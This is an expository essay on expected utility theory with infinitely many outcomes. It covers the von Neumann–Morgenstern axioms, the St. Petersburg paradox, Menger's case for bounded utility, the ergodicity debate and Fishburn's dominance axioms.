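# Expected utility with infinitely many outcomes: unbounded utility and the St. Petersburg paradox

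## What does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem prove, and where does it stop?

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. An agent who follows it gives each possible result of an action a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the probability of the result, adds up the products and takes the action with the largest total. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, but for two centuries there was no good argument for choosing this way rather than, say, looking only at the worst case. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave one in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Starting from an agent's preferences alone, they proved that if those preferences meet a few conditions of coherence, the agent chooses exactly as a maximiser of expected utility would. Their theorem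 covers actions with finitely many possible results. Extending it to infinitely many takes further conditions, which have consequences of their own.

### Lotteries and the three axioms

An outcome is whatever the agent may end up with, such as a sum of money, a meal or an illness. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A simple lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes, so a sure outcome is a simple lottery that gives one result with probability 1. The mixture αP + (1 − α)Q of two lotteries P and Q gives the agent P with probability α and Q with probability 1 − α. Suppose P gives $100 with probability 0.3 and $200 with probability 0.7, while Q gives $100 or $300 with probability 0.5 each. Then 0.1P + 0.9Q gives $100 with probability 0.48, $200 with probability 0.07 and $300 with probability 0.45. The theory considers only these final probabilities, so it makes no difference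 whether the agent draws once or in two stages.

*Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) gives a careful textbook version of the theorem that uses three axioms.

Weak order requires the agent to rank all lotteries, with ties allowed, and to rank them transitively. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a plum must prefer the apple to the plum. Transitivity must also hold for ties, which makes the axiom more demanding than it looks. Fishburn imagines a person who prefers $36 to $35 but is indifferent between either sum and a coin toss for $0 or $100. This person's indifference is not transitive, so the axiom rules it out.

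Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, preserves the preference between them. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. The usual defence is that if the coin lands on water, the two options are the same, and if it doesn't, the choice is between tea and coffee.

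The economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known case against Independence. People often choose $500,000 for certain over a lottery with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But the same people may well choose a 10% chance of $2.5 million over an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these choices violate Independence, because the second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both. Allais took this as evidence against the axiom. The statistician Leonard Savage thought that many people would want to change their choices once they saw the inconsistency.

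The Archimedean axiom, which many authors call Continuity, requires that no lottery be infinitely better or worse than another. If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and some other mixture of P and R is worse than Q. In Fishburn's example, P is $2, Q is $1 and R is execution. An agent who satisfies the axiom will trade the sure dollar for $2 if the attached chance of execution is small enough, for instance the chance that a fair coin lands heads 100 times running, about 1 in 10^30. An agent who refuses at any odds violates it. Many people find this shocking at first, though they cross streets for smaller rewards at much worse odds. Without this axiom, the other axioms give a list of utilities that are compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary, so a later utility matters only when all the earlier ones tie. Fishburn credits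 this result to Hausner in 1954.

### What the axioms deliver

Take any set of lotteries that contains every mixture of its members. The theorem states that an agent's preferences on that set satisfy the three axioms if and only if there is a real-valued function U on the lotteries with two properties. The agent prefers P to Q exactly when U(P) is greater than U(Q), and

U(αP + (1 − α)Q) = αU(P) + (1 − α)U(Q)

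for all P and Q and every α from 0 to 1. A function with the second property is an affine functional: the value of a mixture is the same mixture of the values.

The construction of U starts with a bad lottery B, a better lottery G, and any lottery P between them. As α rises from 0 to 1, the mixture αG + (1 − α)B gets steadily better. The Archimedean axiom rules out a jump past P, so exactly one α makes the mixture as good as P, and U(P) is that α. This gives U(B) = 0 and U(G) = 1, and a lottery as good as a 70% chance of G (and otherwise B) gets 0.7. If P is better than G, some γ makes G as good as γP + (1 − γ)B, and U(P) = 1/γ. Lotteries worse than B get negative numbers in a similar way. U is affine because the axioms let the agent replace a lottery inside a mixture with an equally good one. For example, if P is as good as a 70% chance of G and Q is as good as a 30% chance of G, then a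 fair coin toss between P and Q is as good as a 50% chance of G, so its utility is 0.5, the average of 0.7 and 0.3.

The choice of B and G was arbitrary, but it affects only the zero point and unit of U, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree. Any other affine functional V that represents the same preferences has the form V(P) = aU(P) + b, with a greater than 0. Functions that are not affine, such as the cube of U, can also rank the lotteries correctly, but the value they give a mixture of lotteries is not always the probability-weighted average of the values they give those lotteries.

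This argument doesn't require a notion of one lottery being close to another. Denti (2015) explains in *Expected Utility* that Israel Herstein and John Milnor wrote their 1953 version of the theorem to avoid needing one. Qin and Shubik (2015) restate the Herstein–Milnor axioms, in which Independence requires only that if x and z are equally good, then a coin toss between x and y is as good as a coin toss between z and y. Every axiom concerns mixtures of two lotteries at a time.

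### From U to expected utility

So far U assigns values to whole lotteries, without using expectations. To introduce them, we define the utility of an outcome x as the value of getting x for certain: u(x) = U(x for certain).

Now take a lottery with three outcomes. It gives a bicycle with probability 0.5, a book with probability 0.3 and a parking fine with probability 0.2, and the utilities are 10, 4 and −1. One can describe this lottery as a fair coin toss between the bicycle and a second lottery M, which gives the book with probability 0.6 and the fine with probability 0.4. Because U is affine,

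U(M) = 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2,

and, applying the same property again, the whole lottery has the value 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The expected utility, computed directly, is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × (−1), which is also 6.

The same step works for any finite number of outcomes. Suppose that U equals expected utility for every lottery with n outcomes. A lottery with n + 1 outcomes is a mixture of one sure outcome and a lottery over the other n, so U equals expected utility for it too. By induction, U equals expected utility for every simple lottery.

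### Where the induction stops

Many ordinary choices involve lotteries that are not simple. In one of Fishburn's examples, an official must choose between two ways of building a bridge. Engineers forecast that the more expensive method has a completion date uniformly distributed between two and five years from now, so every instant in that period is a possible outcome. Fishburn takes the natural approach of integrating utility over the dates, but the three axioms do not justify this step.

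To see why, let P give outcome x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Peel off the outcomes one at a time, as with the bicycle. After n steps

U(P) = ½u(x₁) + ¼u(x₂) + … + (1/2ⁿ)u(xₙ) + (1/2ⁿ)U(Tₙ),

where Tₙ is the tail, the lottery that remains when the first n outcomes are gone. Tₙ always has infinitely many outcomes itself, so the peeling never ends in something whose value the induction has already settled.

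The last term need not go to zero, even though its weight 1/2ⁿ does. It goes to zero if the utilities of the tails are bounded, but the three axioms don't require them to be. Suppose every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and U(P) exceeds the expected utility of P by 1. The equation then forces U(Tₙ) to exceed the expected utility of Tₙ by 2ⁿ. The agent values the tail T₁₀ at more than 1,000, although no outcome in it is worth more than 1. These preferences are bizarre, but they break none of the axioms, because an axiom about mixtures of two lotteries never compares an infinite lottery with all of its outcomes at once.

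Spinu and Wakker (2012), in *Expected Utility without Continuity*, use linear algebra to explain where the theorem stops. The values of sure outcomes fix U on the simple lotteries, which are finite combinations of those outcomes. A lottery that is not simple is linearly independent of the sure outcomes, so in principle U can differ from expected utility there, and Fishburn constructs preferences for which it does.

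The theorem therefore holds for infinite lotteries as well as simple ones, giving a function U that represents the preferences and is affine. But for infinite lotteries, the step from U to an expectation of u fails.

### Finite and countable additivity

Whether U is an expectation on infinite lotteries depends on how the expectation is defined, which depends on what counts as a probability distribution. Everyone agrees that probabilities must be finitely additive, meaning that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. Standard probability theory, as Andrey Kolmogorov formulated it in the 1930s, requires countable additivity. For simple lotteries, the two rules are equivalent.

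They come apart when one tries to pick a whole number at random from 1, 2, 3 and so on, with equal chances for all. No number can have a positive probability ε, since any collection of more than 1/ε numbers would then have a total above 1. So each number has probability 0. Under countable additivity the whole set would then have probability 0 as well, when it must have probability 1, and no such distribution exists. Under finite additivity the argument breaks off, because adding up finitely many zeros never reaches the whole set. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, trace this way out to Bruno de Finetti, the probabilist who treated probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. A finitely additive uniform distribution can give each single number 0, the odd numbers 1/2 and the multiples of 10 a probability of 1/10, just as intuition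 asks. (A uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 raises no such difficulty. There, too, each point has probability 0, but the points are uncountably many, and countable additivity has nothing to say about a sum that long.)

Finitely additive distributions that agree on the odd numbers and the multiples of 10 can disagree on other sets, such as the numbers that begin with the digit 1. These make up 56% of the numbers up to 1,999 but only 11% of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps fluctuating as the range grows. Kerkvliet and Meester point out that, without some version of the axiom of choice, one cannot prove that there is a finitely additive distribution which covers every set of whole numbers and gives each single number probability 0. The probabilities of single outcomes completely determine a countably additive discrete lottery, but here they are all zero and give almost no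 information about the distribution.

### What an expectation is

Suppose u is bounded, with all its values between two fixed numbers a and b. To find its expectation under a general lottery P, we can divide the range from a to b into n strips of equal height and find the probability that u falls in each strip, assuming P gives each of these events a probability. Multiplying each probability by the lower edge of its strip and adding the results gives an estimate no higher than the expectation. Using the upper edges gives an estimate no lower than the expectation. The two estimates differ by (b − a)/n, so as n grows they both converge to the expectation of u under P.

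The definition works with finite additivity alone, but the expectation can then exceed the function's value at every outcome. Fishburn considers the function x/(1 + x), which is below 1 at every whole number, under a distribution that gives each whole number probability 0. With ten strips, only the numbers from 1 to 9 lie below the top strip, and together they have probability 0, so the lower estimate is 0.9. With a hundred strips it is 0.99, and the expectation is 1. Countable additivity rules out such cases. Fishburn also shows that the even strips are essential. Another sequence of approximations sets the function to 0 on all large numbers and still eventually rises to the right value at each number, but its expectation is 0 at every stage.

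Suppose u is unbounded and probabilities are countably additive. If u is never negative, its expectation is the limit, as k rises, of the expectation of u capped at k. This limit is either finite or infinite. If u takes both signs, the gains and the losses each have a total defined in this way. The expectation is finite if both totals are finite, +∞ if only the gains are infinite, −∞ if only the losses are infinite, and undefined if both are infinite, since ∞ − ∞ has no value.

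With probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the expectation can be finite, infinite or undefined, depending on the utilities. If the nth outcome has utility n, the expectation is 2. If it has utility 2ⁿ, each outcome contributes 1 to the sum and the expectation is infinite, as with the prizes in the St. Petersburg game. If the utilities are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, the contributions are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, and the total gains and total losses are both infinite. If the contributions are added in that order, the running total alternates between −1 and 0. If they are added with two gains for every loss, it grows without limit. A lottery does not specify an order for adding up its outcomes, so the expectation is undefined.

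Unbounded utility is harder to handle when probabilities are only finitely additive. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), the standard theory of integration for such probabilities needs additional assumptions to handle unbounded functions. The paper treats expectations as linear functionals without deriving them from probabilities. A companion text, *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (2013), develops this approach with infinite values allowed.

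The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not allow infinite values, because U(P) is a real number for every lottery P in the set. U therefore cannot equal the expectation of u where that expectation is infinite or undefined. What conditions must preferences satisfy, beyond the three axioms, for U to equal the expectation of u on infinite lotteries too? And if they satisfy those conditions, must u be bounded?

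## What is the St. Petersburg paradox, and does diminishing utility of money solve it?

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, so the prizes are $2, $4, $8, $16 and so on. The first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each possible result therefore adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected payoff, and since there are infinitely many results, the expected payoff is infinite.

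Anyone who judges gambles by expected money should pay any finite price for a single play. But half of all players win only $2, three quarters win at most $4, and only one in sixteen wins more than $25. The philosopher Ian Hacking estimated that few people would pay even $25 to play. It seems absurd for a rational person to pay a fortune for a game that will almost certainly return a few dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that this is not a paradox in the strict sense, because no contradiction follows.

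### From Nicolaus Bernoulli to Daniel Bernoulli

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713 in a letter to another mathematician, Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In his version, a player throws a die until a six comes up and receives 1 coin if it takes one throw, 2 if it takes two, 4 if it takes three, and so on, doubling with each extra throw. Each term in the expected payoff is 5/3 times the one before it, so the sum is infinite. Montmort replied that such problems were not difficult and only required adding up the series, but he did not add it up himself.

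In 1728 Gabriel Cramer wrote to Nicolaus with a simpler version, in which a coin replaced the die and the prizes were 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on. He proposed that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and he worked this out in two ways. One was a cap. Cramer thought that 20 million coins would give him no more pleasure than 10 million. If we put the cap at 2²⁴ coins, about 16.8 million, his game is worth 13 coins. He knew that people would object to a point beyond which more money is worth nothing, so he also tried a utility equal to the square root of the sum won. The expected utility is then

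½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + … ≈ 1.71,

which is the utility of about 2.9 coins. (The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 2.9 as the expected utility itself, but it is the equivalent sum of money.)

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published his own solution in 1738 in the journal of the St. Petersburg Academy, from which the paradox takes its name. He argued that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Utility is then the logarithm of wealth, so doubling one's wealth always adds the same amount of utility, whether from $2 to $4 or from $512 to $1,024. Each extra dollar adds some utility, but less than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility.

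The calculation is easiest for a player with no other wealth. The utility of winning 2ⁿ dollars is ln(2ⁿ) = n ln 2, so the expected utility of the game is

(1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) × ln 2 = 2 ln 2 = ln 4.

The game is worth the same as $4 for certain. A player who already has w dollars and pays c for a ticket ends up with w − c + 2ⁿ dollars, and the highest acceptable price is the c at which the expected logarithm of that amount equals ln w. This price is about $11 for someone with $1,000 and about $21 for a millionaire. These prices are believable, and diminishing utility removes the paradox for the original game.

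### Menger's reply

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that this solution depends on the particular prizes. If utility increases with money without limit, then for every n some sum of money xₙ has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If the game instead pays xₙ dollars when the first head comes on toss n, each possible outcome adds at least (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is again infinite.

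With Cramer's square root, prizes of 4ⁿ dollars are enough to make expected utility infinite. With the logarithm, we need prizes of e^(2ⁿ) dollars. The first five are about $7, $55, $2,981, $8.9 million and $79 trillion, the last with probability 1/32. This game is much better than the original, and paying a few thousand dollars for it might be sensible. But a player with logarithmic utility and $100,000 would pay all of it, and seven times out of eight would end up with less than $3,000. The same problem arises for any unbounded utility function, though the prizes must be larger if it grows more slowly than the logarithm.

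A bounded utility function avoids the problem. If no sum of money has a utility above some number M, then no lottery has an expected utility above M, and beyond some toss no sum of money is large enough to be the prize Menger's recipe requires. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded, and many economists followed him. Paul Samuelson wrote that Menger's paper "stands above all criticism". Diminishing marginal utility alone doesn't resolve every game of this kind, because a utility function can keep flattening and still have no upper bound.

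### A paradox about money and a paradox about utility

In the modern version of the game, the player wins a prize worth 2ⁿ units of utility instead of a sum of money. Diminishing marginal utility of money doesn't solve this version, because the utility scale already accounts for it. Each prize has a finite utility, but the expected utility of the game is infinite.

Can there be such prizes? An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998), argues that a limit on the utility of each particular good doesn't imply a limit on utility as a whole, since people who are sick of ice cream can still enjoy Mozart. The economist Robert Aumann suggested that the prizes could be open-ended activities, such as climbing a mountain or entering a monastery. Days in Heaven are another candidate.

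These examples are suggestive, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities of the previous section make the question more exact. Suppose getting nothing has utility 0 and a modest good, say a dinner, has utility 1. A prize then has utility 2ⁿ if the agent finds a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of it exactly as good as the dinner for certain. The game therefore needs a prize for which the agent would give up the dinner for a 1 in 1,000 chance, another for which a 1 in a million chance would be enough, and so on without end. An agent who runs out of such prizes has a bounded utility and faces no paradox. If the prizes never run out, the agent's utility is unbounded, which certain further axioms rule out, as a later section proves. Whether people are like this depends on their preferences, and how much pleasure they can feel settles it only if those preferences depend on nothing else.

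### Can the bank pay?

A common practical reply is that nobody could run the game. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers it "is a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank", and Buffon and Fontaine had made similar objections in the eighteenth century. Limiting the bank's funds greatly lowers the expected payoff. Suppose the bank has 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, and pays out all of it if the first head comes on toss 40 or later. The first 40 results each add $1 to the expected payoff. All the later results together have probability 1/2⁴⁰ and pay 2⁴⁰ dollars, so they add $1 between them, and the game is worth $41. In general, a bank with 2ᵏ dollars makes the game worth k + 1 dollars, so doubling the bank's funds adds only $1 to the game's worth. The game would be worth Hacking's $25 if the bank had about $17 million.

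This explains fairly well why people would refuse to pay thousands of dollars to a casino, but it is a weaker defence of expected money. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that a player who gives any positive probability to the bank's being able to pay without limit still faces an infinite expected payoff. One could also replace dollars with something that doesn't run out, or fix the prizes in utility, so that inflation makes no difference.

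The main objection to this reply is that the bank's funds are irrelevant to the agent's preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences among lotteries, including lotteries that nobody will ever sell, so we can still ask which of two such lotteries an agent would prefer and whether the answers are coherent.

Restricting the theory to lotteries with finitely many outcomes would exclude the St. Petersburg game, but it would also exclude ordinary choices such as the one about Fishburn's bridge. The 1998 Stanford entry gives another example, a life insurance policy that pays $100 for every birthday the insured person reaches. The probability of living another year is never exactly zero, so the policy has no largest payout. An insurer can still calculate the policy's expected cost, which is finite, and set a price.

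### Averaging over time

The physicist Ole Peters rejects the expected payoff for another reason. The expected payoff averages over all possible outcomes of a single play, as if many copies of the player each played once and pooled their winnings. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2010) argues that a player who can't share money with these copies should care about the average growth of wealth over a long series of plays. The two averages can differ greatly. Suppose a bet doubles a player's wealth on heads and loses 60% of it on tails. The average factor is (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2, an expected gain of 20% per round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so a player who keeps betting everything will almost certainly be ruined in the long run.

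For the St. Petersburg game, Peters calculates the factor by which one play changes the player's wealth, (w − c + prize)/w. Over many plays, wealth is multiplied by all of these factors in turn. He takes the Tth root of the product of T factors, which is the average growth per play, and lets T go to infinity. Each prize then turns up with a frequency equal to its probability, and the logarithm of the average growth factor is

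½ ln(w − c + first prize) + ¼ ln(w − c + second prize) + … − ln w.

A player should buy the ticket if this is positive. It is the same formula as the expected change in logarithmic utility, so Peters's prices are the same as those of a player with Bernoulli's utility function. He claims that the logarithm comes from the way wealth compounds and requires no assumption about the usefulness of money.

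The argument requires the player to face equivalent gambles repeatedly, carrying wealth over from each one to the next. Peters accepts this and writes that the time average is meaningless without a sequence of equivalent rounds, but the paradox concerns a single play.

Peters also believes that Menger was wrong. Menger's own game pays a player with wealth W the sum W·e^(2ⁿ) − W, so even the smallest prize is about 6.4 times the player's wealth, and someone who pays an entire fortune for a ticket is certain to come out ahead. *Menger 1934 revisited* adds that logarithmic utility limits the price, because the logarithm falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. The player will refuse any price that might leave nothing, which here means W·e² (about 7.4 times W) or more. Arrow's summary of Menger, in which the player would pay any finite amount, is therefore too strong for logarithmic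 utility. But the player will still buy at one cent below that limit, though half the time this leaves a single cent. Peters says that real people would be unwise to follow the rule literally in such a game. The expected utility is still infinite at every price the player accepts, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem cannot accommodate an infinite expectation.

Economists have also objected to the proposal more broadly. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected utility does not assume many copies of the player. It ranks probability distributions and applies even to one person's single choice, and the standard arguments for it, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, do not average over people or time. They also construct a case in which maximizing the average growth rate leads to a bad choice. A player has $10,000 and faces three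 rounds. Under process A, each round divides wealth by 1,000, so the player is certain to end with a fraction of a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies wealth by 10, except that with probability 1 in 10,000 it divides wealth by 10^200,000. Process B leads to $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, and nearly everyone would choose it. But the average growth rate, in powers of ten per round, is −3 for A and about −19 for B, so maximizing it means choosing A.

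Peters's formula is also the expected logarithm, so the example counts equally against logarithmic utility. The logarithm has no lower limit, so a tiny probability of an extreme loss can outweigh an almost certain gain, much as tiny probabilities of extreme gains can outweigh an almost certain loss in Menger's case. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) also objects that Peters cites work by Merton and Samuelson in support of maximising growth, although that work is quite critical of it.

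Some experimental evidence supports Peters. According to *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Meder and colleagues had 18 people choose repeatedly between bets, which added to their money in one condition and multiplied it in the other. The participants' attitudes to risk shifted between the conditions as Peters predicts. Doctor and colleagues doubt the analysis because it treats each choice as the only one, but participants were paid a final sum based on ten randomly chosen rounds from each condition. The bets that multiplied money were also harder to evaluate, which alone may have made people more cautious.

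### What people bid

For most of its history the paradox rested on guesses about what people would pay. In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) collected actual bids for a version that starts at $1. They gave 20 students at Duke University either $5 or $10, and a week later invited them to bid for one play with real money. The experimenters drew a price at random, and a student whose bid exceeded it paid that price and played. Because the bid didn't affect the price, students had no reason to bid less than the game seemed worth. The median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people, most of them readers who had signed up for surveys through a newspaper article, gave hypothetical bids. Their median was $1.50. Almost a third of them bid exactly $1, and a quarter bid more than $2, including one who bid $50,000.

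Such low bids are hard to explain by diminishing utility alone. A player with logarithmic utility and $1,000 would pay about $6 for this version. The small sums the students had received may have held down their real bids, but not their hypothetical ones. When Hayden and Platt capped the largest prize at various levels between $8 and $32,768, the expected payoff ranged from $2.50 to $8.50, but typical bids stayed at $1.50 or $2. When they changed the smallest prize, from one cent up to $4, bids changed in proportion. When they offered 10, 100 or 1,000 plays, people bid more per play.

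Hayden and Platt propose that people value the game at its median payoff. Half of all plays pay $1 and half pay $2 or more, so the median lies between $1 and $2. It doesn't depend on the cap, and it scales with the smallest prize. The median payoff per play rises with the number of plays, because a long series is more likely to include a large prize. Of the participants who explained their bids, 41% referred to the chances of particular results. Hayden and Platt also say there is no paradox, because the game's expected value is undefined. This is a mistake on the usual definition, because the prizes are all positive, so the expected value is defined and is infinite.

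Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, also found that both experts and novices bid roughly as if the first head would come on the second toss, which is its expected position. In the $1 version this predicts a bid of $2. Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2009), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St.Petersburg Lotteries*, tested whether people choose by expected money in games with a fixed maximum number of tosses, where the bank can certainly pay. Blavatskyy, in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, showed that the usual versions of cumulative prospect theory, the leading descriptive account of choice under risk, do not explain the low bids, partly because they give small probabilities extra weight.

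The bids don't test the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which put no conditions on how much anyone should value money. A bid of $1.75 for one game is compatible with them if the bidder's utility function is curved enough, and so is a bid of $50. Only a pattern of choices across several lotteries can break the axioms. Someone who valued every lottery at its median would break them. Such a person prefers a 51% chance of $2 to a sure $1, because the medians are $2 and $1. Suppose each option is replaced with a 90% chance of getting it and a 10% chance of nothing. The chance of $2 falls to about 46%, so the first option's median drops to zero while the second's stays at $1. The preference reverses, which violates Independence. If people do choose this way, the axioms describe them badly, as Allais's choices already suggested, but that doesn't show they have good reason to choose this way. The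 bids also don't settle whether anyone's utility is bounded, because that depends on how people would rank prizes far larger than any experimenter can offer.

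## Which extra axioms extend expected utility to infinitely many outcomes?

The three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give every lottery P a value U(P), but when P has infinitely many outcomes, relating U(P) to the utilities of those outcomes requires a further axiom. One candidate is a dominance axiom, which compares a lottery with each of its possible outcomes and prevents the agent from valuing the lottery above all of them. Another is Countable Independence, which extends Independence from mixtures of two lotteries to mixtures of infinitely many.

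Fishburn developed the dominance approach in *Bounded Expected Utility* (1967) and in his 1970 textbook, which shows how strong the axiom must be for different kinds of lottery.

### The lotteries an agent must rank

The textbook begins with five conditions on the lotteries, three of them mild. Each individual outcome must have a probability, even if it is zero. For any outcome y, the set of outcomes better than y and the set worse than y must each have a probability too, because an expectation depends on the probability that utility falls in a given interval. And getting an outcome for certain must count as a lottery.

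Closure under conditioning further requires that an agent who ranks a lottery also rank that lottery conditional on any set of outcomes with positive probability. For example, the official who faces a completion date uniformly distributed between two and five years from now must also have preferences about a date uniformly distributed between two and three, which is the same lottery conditional on construction taking less than three years. This condition lets us split a lottery into pieces. If a set A of outcomes has probability 0.3, the lottery is a mixture of the lottery conditional on A, with weight 0.3, and the lottery conditional on all other outcomes, with weight 0.7. Because U is affine, the value of the whole lottery is the same weighted average of the values of the two pieces.

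Closure under countable mixtures is the most demanding condition. It requires an agent who ranks infinitely many lotteries to also rank any lottery that chooses among them, with any probabilities that sum to 1. So for any sequence of outcomes, however fast they improve, the agent must rank the lottery that gives them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Menger's game is one such lottery. A later section proves that this condition, combined with even the weakest dominance axiom, forces u to be bounded, so all of the theorems below concern bounded utility. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives other axioms that allow some infinite lotteries without forcing u to be bounded.

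### Three dominance axioms

Fishburn compares three versions of dominance, from the strongest to the weakest:

- A4a: if P is certain to give an outcome better than the lottery Q, then P is at least as good as Q.
- A4b: if P is certain to give an outcome at least as good as the outcome y, then P is at least as good as y.
- A4c: if P is certain to give an outcome better than the outcome y, then P is at least as good as y.

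"Certain" means with probability 1, and each axiom has a matching version for worse outcomes. Savage's axiom P7, discussed in a later section, is slightly stronger than A4a because it also applies when some outcomes of P only tie with Q.

A4a is stronger than A4b because it compares P with any lottery, while A4b compares P only with sure outcomes. The difference matters when, for example, the outcomes have utilities 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, rising toward 1 without reaching it. No outcome is at least as good as all the others, so A4b sets no upper bound on a lottery P that might give any of them. If another lottery is better than all of these outcomes, A4a does set an upper bound on P.

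A4c is weaker than A4b because it does not cover ties. If all of P's possible outcomes tie for best, A4b requires P to be exactly as good as each of them. A4c requires only that P be at least as good as every worse outcome, since no outcome is better than the best.

Fishburn considers all three axioms reasonable in general, though he has a reservation about A4b for people whose indifference is not transitive. Each axiom excludes at least some of the bizarre preferences that the basic axioms allow. For example, A4a excludes the preferences of the agent from the first section, who valued a lottery at more than 1,000 although no outcome was worth more than 1.

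### How much dominance is enough?

The table shows when adding a dominance axiom to the three basic axioms and the five conditions above guarantees that U(P) is the expected utility of P for every lottery the agent ranks. The theorem numbers are from Fishburn's textbook.

| Lotteries the agent ranks | A4a (compare with any lottery) | A4b (compare with outcomes, ties included) | A4c (compare with outcomes, ties excluded) |
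|---|---|---|---|
| Some only finitely additive | Yes (10.1) | No (10.2) | No |
| All countably additive | Yes | Yes (10.3) | No (10.4) |
| All discrete | Yes | Yes | Yes if the agent prefers some outcome to another (10.5), otherwise no (10.6) |

The cells without a number follow from the others. A4a works for every set of lotteries that meets the conditions, so it also works for the narrower kinds. A4c is weaker than A4b, so where A4b fails, A4c fails too. "No" means that some preferences satisfy all the assumptions but do not maximise expected utility.

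### Why A4a works

The proof of Theorem 10.1 first shows that the value of a lottery can't lie outside the range of its outcomes' utilities. Suppose no outcome of P has a utility above d, but U(P) is greater than d. If we mix P with any one of its outcomes x, the value of the mixture falls continuously from U(P) to u(x), which is at most d, as the weight on x rises from 0 to 1. So some mixture R has a value between d and U(P). R is better than every outcome of P, so by A4a it is at least as good as P. But U(R) is less than U(P), a contradiction. The same argument in reverse rules out a value below the range.

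The rest of the proof cuts the range of utilities into slices. Fishburn's bridge shows how. Suppose the official's utility for completing the expensive bridge t years from now is −(t − 2)² − 5, so the utilities run from −5 at two years to −14 at five. Cut this range into three slices of height 3. Since the date is uniformly distributed, the top slice (from −8 to −5) has probability 0.577, the middle slice 0.239 and the bottom slice 0.184. The lottery is a mixture of its three conditional lotteries, so

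U(P) = 0.577 × U(top) + 0.239 × U(middle) + 0.184 × U(bottom).

The value of each conditional lottery must lie within its slice. If we put each value at the bottom of its slice, the total is −9.82, and if we put each at the top, it is −6.82, so U(P) lies between these two numbers. They are the lower and upper estimates from the definition of an expectation in the first section. As the slices get thinner, both converge to the expected utility, −8, so U(P) must equal −8.

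This justifies using an integral to calculate expected utility, which the basic axioms couldn't do. The cheaper method costs $100 million instead of $150 million but takes between three and seven years, and the official's utility for a method that takes t years is −(t − 2)². The cheaper method's expected utility is about −10.33, so the official should pay the extra $50 million.

The proof uses only finitely many slices at a time, so it never requires summing infinitely many probabilities. This is why A4a works even for lotteries that are only finitely additive.

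### Lotteries that escape A4b

Fishburn's counterexample for A4b takes the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as outcomes, with u(x) = x/(1 + x). The agent ranks all finitely additive lotteries over them. Some of these lotteries put probability on the whole numbers without putting it on any number in particular. To measure this, take the probability that the lottery gives a number above N, and let N go to infinity. The limit is the probability that escapes to infinity. It is 0 for every countably additive lottery, and 1 for a uniform lottery on the whole numbers, which gives probability 0 to every finite set. The agent's values are

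U(P) = expected utility of P + probability that escapes to infinity.

Both terms are affine, so U satisfies the three basic axioms. It also satisfies A4b. If no outcome of P is better than some number z, then no outcome is above z, so no probability escapes and the bonus is zero. U(P) is then the expected utility, which is at most u(z). If no outcome of P is worse than y, the expected utility is at least u(y), and so is U(P), because the bonus is never negative.

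The uniform lottery has an expected utility of 1, as the first section showed, and the bonus raises its value to 2. Suppose a lottery R gives the uniform lottery with probability 0.6 and the number 0 otherwise. Its value is 1.2, so the agent prefers R to every whole number. The agent also prefers the uniform lottery to R, even though the uniform lottery can only give whole numbers. This violates A4a. An expected utility maximiser would value R at 0.6 and prefer the number 2 for certain, which has a utility of 2/3.

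Countable additivity repairs A4b. Suppose the utilities of a lottery's outcomes approach d from below but never reach it. Under countable additivity, the total probability of the outcomes with utilities below d − ε approaches 1 as ε shrinks to zero. By A4b, the lottery conditional on those outcomes has a value of at most d. The lottery conditional on the other outcomes has a bounded value, and their probability shrinks to zero, so the value of the whole lottery can't exceed d either.

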